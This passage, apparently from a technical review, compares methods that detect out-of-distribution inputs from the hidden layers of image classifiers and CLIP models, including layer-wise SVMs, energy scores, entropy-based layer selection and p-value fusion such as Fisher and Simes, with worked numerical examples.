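| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 91.7% / 95.2% | 61.4% / 73.8% | 98.3% / 98.7% |
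| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 81.3% / 84.2% | 79.1% / 80.7% | 91.1% / 95.4% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 82.3% / 87.9% | 56.7% / 66.8% | 96.8% / 97.7% |

The SVM did best in every row, and perturbation explains little of its advantage. But the comparison favours the SVM in two ways. TinyImageNet had already been used to choose the layer, which gave the SVM an advantage on this dataset. The Mahalanobis detector used only the logits, which omit the penultimate-layer directions that make Mahalanobis distance effective. The values with perturbation are also optimistic for every detector that uses it, because Abdelzad and colleagues tuned the perturbation size on 20% of each OOD dataset.

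SVHN provides a fairer test because it wasn't used to choose the layer. Without perturbation, the SVM's AUROC on SVHN ranged from 92.5% to 98.7% across the four networks, between 2.4 and 10.2 percentage points above ODIN's. So choosing the layer on TinyImageNet doesn't fully explain the SVM's advantage.

For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the best layer did not depend on which OOD dataset was used. The 13th layer had the lowest error on all four that were tested (TinyImageNet, SVHN and two sets of scenes, LSUN and iSUN). This may not hold for other datasets, because three of the four consist of photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and an early layer may be reacting to traces of the resizing.

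The choice of detector may also have favoured earlier layers. In a two-dimensional map of the ResNet's penultimate layer, the CIFAR-10 images formed ten clusters, one per class, while in the chosen layer they formed a single cluster. A single cluster suits a one-class SVM, which treats all ID data as one group. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the one-class SVM did poorly on the penultimate layer. A detector with a separate reference for each class might therefore work best on a later layer of the same network.

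### Energy at every layer

Guglielmo and Masana didn't fit a detector to each layer. They applied the energy formula directly to the layer's activations,

E_l(x) = −T · log( sum of exp(activation / T) over all activations in layer l ),

and computed this score for every layer of a ResNet-18, including convolutional and batch-normalisation layers. The exponential gives most of the weight to the largest activations. With T = 1, a layer with the activations 1, 1, 1, 1 has an energy of −2.39, while one with the activations 4, 0, 0, 0 has an energy of −4.05, although both have the same mean. The energy of a hidden layer is therefore mainly a measure of how strong its peaks are.

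They then used an oracle that knew which inputs were OOD to choose the best hidden layer. When the training data was CIFAR-10, this layer reached an AUROC of 90.25% on near-OOD data and 96.00% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.58% and 91.21% for the logits. The gain was 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 points on SVHN.

These numbers are an upper limit for this score, not the performance of a usable detector. The oracle also chose the sign of the score, which an engineer without OOD data wouldn't know. Energy is normally higher for OOD inputs, but in some hidden layers it was lower, and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction gave the better result. This choice can make a large difference. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that energy had an average AUROC of only 36.17% in the final layer of one network, and reversing the score would raise that to 63.83%.

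The results for covariate shift were more striking. On CIFAR-10-C, the best hidden layer beat the logits on all 19 corruptions (the usual 15 and 4 extra ones), and the average AUROC rose from 78.1% to 93.9%. For Gaussian noise, it rose from 84.39% to 99.65%, and for colour saturation changes, from 57.47% to 90.97%. Several layers throughout the network beat the logits, but Guglielmo and Masana single out the initial ones as good candidates. For semantic shift, the best layers tended to come later.

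This is the clearest evidence that the best layer for detection depends on the kind of shift, because both experiments used the same network, training data and score. It matches the prediction that covariate shift shows up in early layers and semantic shift in late ones.

### What happens without the oracle?

A detector could use all the layers instead of choosing one. Guglielmo and Masana collected the energies of all layers into one vector per image and compared it with the vectors of the training images in three ways: the Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, and the reconstruction error of a small autoencoder trained on those vectors. This also removes the need to decide whether high or low energy indicates a shift. If the training images have energies around −10 in some layer, energies of −5 and −15 are both unusual.

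| Score, with CIFAR-10 as training data | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen by the oracle | 90.25% | 96.00% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.53% | 87.59% |
| All layers, nearest neighbours | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| All layers, autoencoder | 81.77% | 86.24% |

All three methods did worse than the logits on average. The Mahalanobis version beat the logits on handwritten digits, SVHN and Textures, but its AUROC on a set of scenes was 63.73%, compared with 89.25% for the logits. (The paper's text attributes the three gains to the nearest-neighbour version, but its table shows that they belong to the Mahalanobis version.) The hidden layers clearly contained useful evidence, but these methods couldn't extract it without information about which layers were reliable.

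Guglielmo and Masana repeated the experiment with four training sets and three kinds of network, giving 12 comparisons each on near-OOD and far-OOD data. The best hidden layer, chosen by the oracle, beat the logits in 10 of the far-OOD comparisons but only 6 of the near-OOD ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC was 80.91% with the logits and 71.57% with the best hidden layer. These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns only the best possible detector for each layer. Energy may be a poor way to score layers whose activations aren't meant to be class scores.

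### Training the hidden layers to help

Guglielmo and Masana also tried changing the network so that energy would work better in its hidden layers. They added a loss to every hidden convolutional layer during training, using ImageNet pictures as examples of OOD data. For layer l, the loss is

mean over ID images of max(0, E_l − m_in)² + mean over OOD images of max(0, m_out − E_l)²,

with m_in = −25 and m_out = −7. An ID image with an energy of −20 is above its limit and adds a penalty of 5² = 25, while one at −30 adds nothing. An OOD image at −10 is below its limit and adds 3² = 9. Training therefore pushes ID energies below −25 and OOD energies above −7 in each of these layers, alongside the ordinary classification loss.

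| Training data | Far-OOD, logits | Far-OOD, best hidden layer | Far-OOD, with the new loss | Accuracy without the loss | Accuracy with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.86% | 90.42% | 98.48% | 82.33% | 78.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.86% | 86.98% | 94.06% | 54.83% | 50.05% |

Detection improved a lot, but classification accuracy fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, which is a large loss for a system whose main task is to classify. The networks were also weak to begin with (82.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.01% for Abdelzad and colleagues' ResNet-44), so the gains may not carry over to better classifiers.

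It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from applying the loss to hidden layers. The networks trained without the new loss saw no OOD images, so some of the improvement may come from training on those images. A fairer test would train two networks on the same OOD images and apply the energy loss to the logits of one and the hidden layers of the other.

The benefit didn't extend to every corruption. The network with the new loss did worse than the logits on Gaussian blur, motion blur, zoom blur and JPEG compression, all of which remove fine detail. The OOD images used in training showed different subjects, so they may have trained the layers to respond to unfamiliar content but not to missing detail.

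### Reading every layer through the final layer's head

Meza De la Jara and colleagues studied much larger networks, pretrained on broad collections of images. Their main experiments used CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. It can classify pictures without training on the chosen classes by comparing each picture with a written description of every class, such as "a photo of a dog".

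The OOD score Maximum Concept Matching works like the maximum softmax probability. It computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each class description, applies softmax, and takes the largest value. For a picture with similarities of 0.30 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.10 to "horse", the score is 0.367 at a temperature of 1. A low score suggests the picture matches none of the descriptions.

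To score an earlier layer, they passed its activations through the unmodified head, the last part of the network. The head normally receives only the final layer's activations and converts them into class scores or, in CLIP, into a form comparable with text.

Besides CLIP, they tested an ordinary vision transformer trained on labelled images, three networks trained on images without labels (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo-v3), and two newer networks that also learn from text (SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder). The ID data were ImageNet-1K, and the OOD data were pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures.

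Most of these networks had their highest AUROC and lowest FPR95 at the final layer. Earlier layers occasionally did better, such as layer 3 of DINOv2, which had a lower FPR95, but no single earlier layer did so consistently.

Averaging the scores of several layers worked better. Combining the final layer with two to five well-chosen others gave the largest gains, and CLIP benefited most. Larger combinations tended to add noise, and in the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 they raised FPR95.

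When layers are averaged, the mean difference between ID and OOD scores is the average of the layers' differences, so the paper can't be right to claim, as part of its mathematical argument, that averaging makes this difference larger than in any single layer. Averaging can help only by reducing noise, so a weak layer is worth adding only if its errors differ enough from those of the final layer. For example, if layer A separates ID from OOD scores by 0.10 on average and layer B by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both, their average has a separation of 0.08. If the two layers make independent errors, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.071, and the separation rises from 1.00 standard deviations for layer A alone to 1.13. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.095 and the separation falls to 0.84 standard deviations.

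### Choosing layers by entropy

Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose layers using unlabelled ID images and a measure of how spread out those images' scores are. Using OOD images to choose the layers would repeat the problem in Abdelzad and colleagues' search.

1. List every combination of up to five layers that includes the final one. For a network with 12 layers, there are 562.
2. For each combination, average the scores of its layers for every ID image.
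3. Sort these averages into the bins of a histogram, and compute the entropy H = −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of images in bin b.
4. Use the combination with the lowest entropy for all future inputs.

A combination that puts 90% of the ID images in one bin and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.33, while one that spreads them evenly over four bins has an entropy of 1.39, so the method ranks the first higher. The idea is that ID scores concentrated in a narrow range leave more room for OOD scores to fall outside it.

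The method relies on an observed tendency for lower entropy to go with a lower FPR95 across many combinations of layers in CLIP. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good detection, though. A score that gives every picture the same value has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance.

The table shows FPR95 for three sizes of CLIP. The first value in each cell is for the final layer alone, and the second is for the layers chosen by entropy.

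| OOD data | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% / 15.98% | 33.85% / 12.02% | 24.91% / 25.15% |
| SUN | 37.41% / 45.58% | 40.99% / 28.98% | 29.58% / 29.21% |
| Places | 43.67% / 35.71% | 46.71% / 35.69% | 35.51% / 35.02% |
| Textures | 57.34% / 25.51% | 60.90% / 39.36% | 58.65% / 58.99% |
| Average | 42.27% / 30.70% | 45.61% / 29.01% | 37.16% / 37.09% |

For ViT-B/16, the average share of OOD images accepted fell by 11.6 percentage points, but more than two thirds of this improvement came from Textures, which is a flawed OOD set for ImageNet. On SUN, the chosen layers increased the share by 8.2 points. Detection improved on Places, which also consists of scenes, so a preference for objects over scenes can't explain the worse result on SUN. The method uses one set of layers for every input, and a set that works well for textures may not suit all scenes.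 Detection improved on all four datasets with ViT-B/32 and hardly changed with ViT-L/14.

AUROC for near-OOD detection with CLIP also rose, from 73.53% to 80.98% on NINCO and from 62.71% to 70.44% on SSB-Hard. These gains matter because Textures can't account for them, and because hidden layers were least reliable on near-OOD data in the energy experiments.

Adding intermediate layers improved stronger detectors by less. CSP, for example, adds descriptions of things outside the ID classes so that an OOD image has something else to match. With ViT-B/16, adding intermediate layers lowered its average FPR95 from 17.51% to 15.52%. Some of the 11.6-point gain over the basic score may therefore overlap with improvements that other methods already provide.

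The entropy rule did better than the other rules in the comparison, but Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that choosing layers at random performed similarly on average, although the results varied much more from one choice to another. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging several layers, with entropy mainly helping to avoid bad combinations.

The rule also depends on the number of histogram bins. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found stable results with 16 to 128 bins. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) found that changing the number of bins changed AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points when they had fewer than 1,000 ID images. With so few images, each bin's share is a noisy estimate. They therefore average the entropies computed with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins.

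A set of layers chosen for one dataset may not be the best for another. Meza De la Jara and colleagues ranked layer combinations for ImageNet and for Pascal-VOC, a set of object photographs, and only 4 of the 50 best appeared in both lists. They conclude that no fixed set of layers works everywhere. But those four combinations had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, while using entropy to choose layers separately for each dataset gave 28.8%. A shared set would have been only slightly worse here, although finding these four required OOD data.

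### How much depends on the shift?

The OOD images in the three studies differed in ways that should affect which layer detects them best. Abdelzad and colleagues used random noise, house numbers and shrunken photographs, all of which can differ from CIFAR images in their simplest patterns. They didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which have similar image quality and differ only in the objects shown. Their results are therefore good evidence that earlier layers can detect unusual appearance, but weak evidence about detecting unfamiliar objects.

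Results on TinyImageNet differed widely between two studies that used CIFAR-10 as the training data. Abdelzad and colleagues' SVM, in the middle of a ResNet-44, reached an AUROC of 98.3%, whereas even the oracle's best layer in Guglielmo and Masana's ResNet-18 reached only 92.26%. The gap could come from the score, the network or how each team prepared the images, since different preparation can change the task even when the dataset has the same name.

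The type of shift can't fully explain which layer works best. Meza De la Jara and colleagues included Textures, whose surface patterns should be easy for early layers to detect, and still found the final layer best in most networks, but SAID detected Textures best at an earlier layer.

### Architecture and training objective

Abdelzad and colleagues found that the best layer for detection differed between architectures, even with the same training images and detector. For CIFAR-10, it was almost at the start of VGG-16 but near the middle of ResNet-44. ResNet's shortcuts may preserve simple patterns into deeper layers, but the two networks were also trained differently, so the shortcuts may not be the reason.

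The size of the gain also varied. Guglielmo and Masana's results for networks trained on ImageNet-1K list the AUROC of the logits first, then that of the oracle's best hidden layer.

| Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.89% / 79.04% | 89.47% / 89.75% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 65.16% / 85.24% | 81.65% / 94.49% |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.93% / 74.06% | 78.71% / 88.43% |

ResNet-50 had the best logits and gained the least from its hidden layers, so a large gain may partly reflect a weak output. This result also counts against late compression as the main explanation. If it were, ResNet-50's hidden layers should have been especially useful, because it was the one widely used ImageNet network in which Harun, Lee and colleagues found a tunnel.

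In a transformer, "layer" can also mean either a whole block or one of the processing steps inside it. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, attached classifiers to eight points within each block of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the best classifier using activations from inside the feedforward part of a block was 61.85% accurate, compared with 58.20% for the best one using a whole block's output. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the best classifier using a whole block's output was more accurate (92.07% compared with 85.30%). Guglielmo and Masana scored layers inside the blocks of their transformer, so their results are hard to compare with those for whole blocks.

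Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's gains from combining layers to the fact that its layers contain different information but often agree on the most likely class. Combining them therefore adds information without producing contradictory scores. Combining layers made little difference in the transformer trained on labelled images, where neighbouring layers were more alike and the early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes.

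Training on captions isn't enough to explain this, because SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder also learn from text but lack CLIP's robustness, and the large CLIP model gained almost nothing. The networks differ in size, training data and architecture as well as training objective. To isolate the objective's effect, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same images with and without captions.

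### Own statistics or a borrowed head

The three studies also scored hidden layers in different ways. Abdelzad and colleagues fitted a separate SVM to each layer's training activations as a reference. Guglielmo and Masana scored single layers with an energy score that used no reference. Meza De la Jara and colleagues used a head trained for the final layer, which may hide much of what an earlier layer contains.

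For example, suppose the final head computes the logits (5h₁, −5h₁) for "dog" and "cat", where h₁ is the first of two activations. In an earlier layer, the training dogs have activations near (0, 1), and the second activation has a standard deviation of 0.2. An OOD picture has activations (0, 3) there. The head ignores the second activation, so it gives both the dogs and the OOD picture the logits (0, 0) and a maximum softmax probability of 0.5. A detector with statistics for that earlier layer would measure the OOD picture as 10 standard deviations from the mean.

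Shortcuts between blocks reduce this problem. Each block adds its result to the activations it received, so a pattern can keep the same position in the activation vector through several layers, and the final head may still respond to it. This isn't guaranteed in CLIP's ResNet versions, because their layers have different numbers of channels. Meza De la Jara and colleagues therefore mixed the channels with random weights before applying the head.

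The data processing inequality supports the view that the head matters. Each layer is computed from the one before it, so evidence in the final layer can't be missing from an earlier one. If the final layer gives better results, the earlier layer's evidence must be harder to use, at least for the score in question. The nearly equal class probabilities in the early layers of the label-trained transformer fit this explanation, because they make a score based on the largest probability less informative, even if the activations themselves are unusual.

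Odonnat and colleagues provide indirect support, since they measured classification accuracy, which isn't a reliable guide to detection. They trained a separate classifier for every layer instead of reusing the final head. After they fine-tuned the transformer on the test dataset's own training images, classification worked best at the end of the network. Without fine-tuning, accuracy in the last layers fell below that of intermediate layers as the shift became stronger.

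Two other results suggest that the head is only part of the explanation. Rai and colleagues also reused the final projection in versions of CLIP trained on medical images, and still found that early layers worked best for tissue samples and middle layers for brain scans. Conversely, SAID gave every layer its own reference, but the final layer remained best on NINCO. Measuring the head's effect directly would require scoring the same layers both ways on the same network and images, which none of the three main studies did.

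The table gives the best depth in each setting. It includes the score, because a different one might have changed the result.

| Shift | Model | Score | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken photographs and house numbers | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | One-class SVM | 13th residual layer, near the middle |
| Shrunken photographs (TinyImageNet) | ResNet-44, CIFAR-100 | One-class SVM | 9th residual layer, near the middle |
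| Shrunken photographs (TinyImageNet) | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | One-class SVM | Second convolutional layer, or the pooling layer after it |
| Unfamiliar classes | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Energy, layer and sign chosen by an oracle | Usually a later hidden layer |
| Corruptions such as noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Energy, layer and sign chosen by an oracle | Early layers are good candidates |
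| Species, scenes and textures | Most of the seven kinds of pretrained network | Confidence through the final head | Final layer, if used alone |
| Species, scenes and textures | CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | Average confidence over several layers | Final layer plus two to five others |
| Unfamiliar objects in NINCO | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | SAID | Final layer |
| Textures and corruptions | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K | SAID | Earlier layers |

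## How are several layers combined when the shift is unknown?

The best layer for detecting a shift depends on the shift, so an engineer can't pick it in advance when the shift is unknown. In *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) fitted a separate detector to each of 13 layers in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The fifth layer was best at detecting house numbers from SVHN, while the last was best at detecting scenes from LSUN. Layer fusion combines the scores of several layers into one, so the engineer doesn't have to pick a single layer but still has to choose a rule for combining the scores.

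### Mean, maximum and weighted sum

Suppose a network has ten layers whose OOD scores are independent and, on ID inputs, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We could combine the scores by taking their mean, their maximum, or a weighted sum. Suppose we fitted the weights to OOD images that only layer 1 detects, so layer 1 has all the weight. To reject 5% of ID inputs, the threshold would be 0.52 for the mean, 2.57 for the maximum and 1.64 for the weighted sum.

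| Scores of an OOD input | Mean | Maximum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in layer 1, 0 elsewhere | 0.4, accepted | 4, rejected | 4, rejected |
| 4 in layer 9, 0 elsewhere | 0.4, accepted | 4, rejected | 0, accepted |
| 1.5 in every layer | 1.5, rejected | 1.5, accepted | 1.5, accepted |

The mean suits a shift that raises many scores slightly, and the maximum suits one that raises a single score a lot. The weighted sum works well only if new OOD inputs affect the same layers as the examples used to fit the weights. Lee and colleagues' detector, which fits its weights by logistic regression, has this weakness. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) adds that fitted weights give a linear boundary between ID and OOD scores, so other kinds of OOD input can fall on the ID side.

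SAID (2026) and Meza De la Jara and colleagues' method (2025) avoid fitted weights by taking a plain average. The 2025 method first uses entropy to choose the layers. The Gram detector puts the layers' deviations on a common scale and then adds them up.

### The maximum: LA-OOD

Wang and colleagues' detector, LA-OOD, uses the maximum.

1. In each layer, average every channel over its positions and standardise the results using the training images.
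2. Fit a one-class SVM to each layer, with ν = 0.001 so that very few training images fall outside the boundary.
3. Fine-tune the network and the SVMs together.
4. For a new input, compute the OOD score in every layer and keep the highest.

Wang and colleagues tuned the SVMs' similarity scale, γ, on pseudo-outliers rather than the real OOD images that engineers often use. They made the pseudo-outliers by finding activation vectors at the edge of the ID training data and shifting them outwards. They used these only to choose γ, and trained the SVMs on ID images alone.

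The fine-tuning step alternates between two updates. With the SVMs fixed, it adjusts the network to reduce

classification loss + (λ/2) · Σ_l Σ_ij α_i α_j k(a_i, a_j),

where l runs over the layers, α_i is the weight of training vector a_i in that layer's SVM, k is the similarity between two vectors, and λ controls the importance of the second term. It then recomputes the activations and refits the SVMs. LA-OOD is therefore not purely post-hoc.

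It's unclear whether this fine-tuning helps. Wang and colleagues intended it to reduce the SVMs' training errors, but the second term falls when the support vectors become less similar, which should make the ID data harder to enclose. They don't compare results with and without fine-tuning.

They tested LA-OOD on LSUN, TinyImageNet, SVHN, Textures and a set of artificial single-colour images. The table gives the average AUROC over these five sets. The "single layer" column is Abdelzad and colleagues' method, with iSUN as the OOD data for choosing the layer.

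| Network and training data | Softmax | ODIN | Single layer | LA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.87% | 90.92% | 91.68% | 94.04% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 88.65% | 87.55% | 91.23% | 94.80% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 90.30% | 91.54% | 88.91% | 93.70% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.79% | 71.52% | 73.85% | 86.02% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 72.73% | 76.83% | 76.13% | 83.37% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 77.79% | 78.83% | 72.55% | 86.25% |

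LA-OOD had the best average in every row, but the single-colour images account for part of its lead. For VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, leaving those images out reduces LA-OOD's advantage over softmax from 13.2 percentage points to 8.0.

On LSUN, LA-OOD did worse than both softmax and ODIN in all three networks trained on CIFAR-100. With VGG-16 it was close to softmax (72.48% compared with 73.00%), but with ResNet-34 it was more than 10 points behind (65.25% compared with 75.63%). In the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the last two SVMs detected most of the LSUN images, while the first seven detected most of the house numbers, textures and plain colours. If the CIFAR-100 networks behave similarly, their early layers may add little on LSUN except false alarms.

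The main drawback of taking the maximum over layers is false alarms. If 13 independent layers each reject 5% of ID inputs, 49% of ID inputs are rejected by at least one layer. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each layer may reject only about 0.4%, so rejecting an input requires much stronger evidence from any one layer.

In LA-OOD, a bad layer can't cancel the evidence from a good one. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, the twelfth layer had an AUROC of only 37.80% on the five OOD sets combined, so it usually ranked OOD images as more normal than ID ones. LA-OOD still reached 85.34%, slightly above the best single layer's 83.71%.

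These results are also less likely than earlier ones to depend on resizing artefacts. Wang and colleagues found that the usual linear interpolation left artefacts that made shrunken images easy to detect, so they used Lanczos interpolation instead. On images resized this way, the single-layer method reached only 51.91% on LSUN for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, barely better than chance. This supports the suspicion that some of the strong early-layer results came from resizing, although Abdelzad and colleagues used a different ResNet.

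### Combining p-values

LA-OOD standardises the activations but not the SVM scores, so a score of 0.1 may be common in one layer and rare in another. Converting the scores to p-values puts them on a common scale. A layer's p-value is the share of ID images whose scores are at least as unusual as the new input's. If 40 of 1,000 ID images score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 0.04.

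Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, combine p-values using two standard tests. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms:

F = −2 · Σ ln(p_l).

Suppose three layers have p-values of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50. Their natural logarithms are −3.22, −1.61 and −0.69, which add up to −5.52, so F = −2 × (−5.52) = 11.04. If the layers are independent, F for ID inputs follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, two per layer. The probability that F is 11.04 or more is then about 0.087. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore accepts this input, although it would have rejected it using the first layer alone.

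The Simes test gives more weight to the strongest evidence. With m layers, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th one by m/i, and takes the smallest result. For the same three layers, the products are 0.12, 0.30 and 0.50, so the combined p-value is 0.12.

| p-values in three layers | Combined by Fisher | Combined by Simes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.12 |
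| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 0.001, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

Fisher's method behaves like a mean in that weak evidence from many layers adds up. Simes' method behaves more like a maximum and gives the stronger result when only one layer is unusual.

### Why correlated layers cause false alarms

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so neighbouring layers often find the same inputs unusual. Fisher's method counts this repetition as new evidence. In the extreme case where three layers are exact copies, each with a p-value of 0.10, the correct combined p-value is still 0.10, but Fisher's method gives 0.032. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it would reject every input whose shared p-value is below about 0.12, so the true rate would be about 12%.

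Haroush and colleagues correct for this by setting the threshold from the F values of ID images instead of from the chi-squared distribution. In the example with three copies, the threshold rises from 12.59 to 17.97, and the detector rejects 5% of ID images as intended. This calibration needs no model of how the layers depend on one another, because the ID images pass through the same network and their F values already reflect that dependence.

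Calibration controls false alarms, but correlation between layers still reduces the test's power. When layers are correlated, F varies more among ID images, so the threshold has to be higher. Haroush and colleagues found that correlations in a ResNet-34 faded quickly with distance between layers, but persisted between distant layers in a DenseNet. They suggest this is why their detector performed worse on DenseNets. They also tried grouping weakly correlated layers, using Fisher's method within each group and Simes across groups, but this improved results only slightly.

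Another option is a rule that stays valid however the p-values depend on each other, such as doubling their average. *p-DkNN* (2022) relies on a general result of this kind to average p-values across layers. Such rules can be very cautious. For p-values of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.50, doubling the average gives 0.49, while Fisher's method gives 0.087.

The calibration images must not come from the network's training set, because a network's activations on images it has learned from may differ from those on new ones. With separate images, Haroush and colleagues prove two limits on false alarms:

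- If the detector tests an input against every class and rejects it only when all the p-values are at most α, the false-alarm rate is at most α.
- If it tests only the predicted class, the rate is at most α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy). For α = 5% and a classifier with 94% accuracy, this is 10.7%.

The second limit is higher because it counts every misclassified input as a possible false alarm. Both limits rely on ID inputs in deployment coming from the same distribution as the calibration images, and neither measures how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

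### What Fisher's method achieves in practice

Haroush and colleagues' main detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), takes the maximum of each feature map and converts it into a two-sided p-value, so unusually low maxima count as well as unusually high ones. It then combines the p-values of the channels in each layer with Simes' method, and combines the resulting layer p-values with Fisher's method.

Their comparison of Fisher and Simes for the last step comes closest to directly testing a mean against a maximum. The table gives the average share of OOD images detected when 95% of ID images are accepted, over 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data.

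| Summary of each feature map | Combination of channels | Layers combined by Fisher | Layers combined by Simes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Simes | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Maximum | Fisher | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Mean | Simes | 91.1% | 87.9% |
| Mean | Fisher | 89.8% | 80.1% |

Fisher was better in all four rows, which suggests that these OOD images were unusual in many layers rather than just one. The best version using a single layer near the end of the network caught only 64.7%. However, the OOD images were house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs shown to networks trained on house numbers, and shrunken scenes and objects, so the benchmark contains hardly any near-OOD data.

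They also replaced the fitted weights in Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector with Fisher's method. The average share caught rose from 83.9% to 86.7%, even though the new version didn't use input perturbation. But for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images caught fell from 66.5% to 22.9%.

For the main results, Haroush and colleagues estimated the p-values from the network's own training images to make the comparison with other detectors fair. The theoretical limits therefore don't apply to those results. In a separate test with held-out images, MaSF caught an average of 98.1% of OOD images across 12 combinations, the same as in the main experiment for those combinations.

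MaSF was worse than softmax at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where the early layers add mostly noise. Giving the final layer more weight helped with these near-OOD images but made the detector worse at other tasks. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, giving the final layer 75% of the weight reduced the share of house-number images detected from 98.4% to 80.0%. An engineer who doesn't know the shift can't tell which weight is right.

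### Treating the layers as a trajectory

Dadalto and colleagues treat an input's layer scores as a curve, or trajectory, and compare it with the average curve of the training images.

1. For each layer, compute the mean activation vector of every class.
2. Score an input in that layer by the length of its activation vector times the cosine of its angle to each class mean, averaged over the classes with the softmax probabilities as weights.
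3. Divide each layer's score by the highest score among the training images, so that the layers have similar scales.
4. Multiply the resulting curve by the average training curve, layer by layer, and add up the products. A low total suggests an OOD input.

Suppose the average training curve over three layers is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). An input with this curve scores 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.25, while an OOD input with the curve (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.62.

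The curve's shape matters less than you might expect from the method's name. An input whose curve is (0.9, 0.9, 0.325), falling sharply where the average curve rises, also scores 1.25. Shuffling the layers wouldn't change any score, and Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that the method is equivalent to a linear model. It is a weighted sum whose weights come from ID images, which avoids the bias of fitting them to one OOD set.

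On four OOD sets for ImageNet, the method averaged 94.5% AUROC with a ResNet-50, compared with 93.0% for ReAct, a detector that caps large penultimate-layer activations before computing the energy. With a ViT-B/16 transformer, the method reached 86.8%, below the 88.2% of a Mahalanobis detector on the penultimate layer. Using Mahalanobis distances as the layer scores raised the method's AUROC to 88.8%.

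Dadalto and colleagues also compared several ways of combining the same layer scores, using a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 90.5% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 80.1% |
| All layers, isolation forest | 85.6% |
| All layers, Euclidean distance | 86.9% |
| All layers, one-class SVM | 87.0% |
| All layers, trajectory method | 92.4% |

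An isolation forest scores an input by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data. All four general-purpose methods did worse than the penultimate layer alone. Guglielmo and Masana's attempts to combine the energies of all layers also did worse on average than the logits alone.

The trajectory method beat the penultimate layer by 1.9 points, but most of that gain came from Textures, which includes many objects from ImageNet classes. Its average advantage on the other three datasets was 0.3 points, and it did worse on iNaturalist (92.8% compared with 95.2%). It also brought no clear gain on near-OOD data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% for nearest neighbours.

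### Stopping early: MOOD

All these rules require running the whole network. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) saves computation by choosing one depth for each input and stopping there. It uses MSDNet, a network with classifiers at several depths, so applying the method to an ordinary trained network requires adding and training these classifiers.

MOOD chooses the depth from the image's complexity, which it measures as the number of bits in a losslessly compressed copy, such as a PNG file. A plain image compresses well because its pixels are predictable. If L(x) is the compressed size, L_max is the largest size among the ID images, and k is the number of classifiers, then

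exit = min(⌈k · L(x) / L_max⌉, k),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose there are five classifiers and the most complex ID image takes up 3,000 bytes. An image of 500 bytes leaves at the first exit (5 × 500/3,000 = 0.83, rounded up to 1), and one of 2,000 bytes leaves at the fourth.

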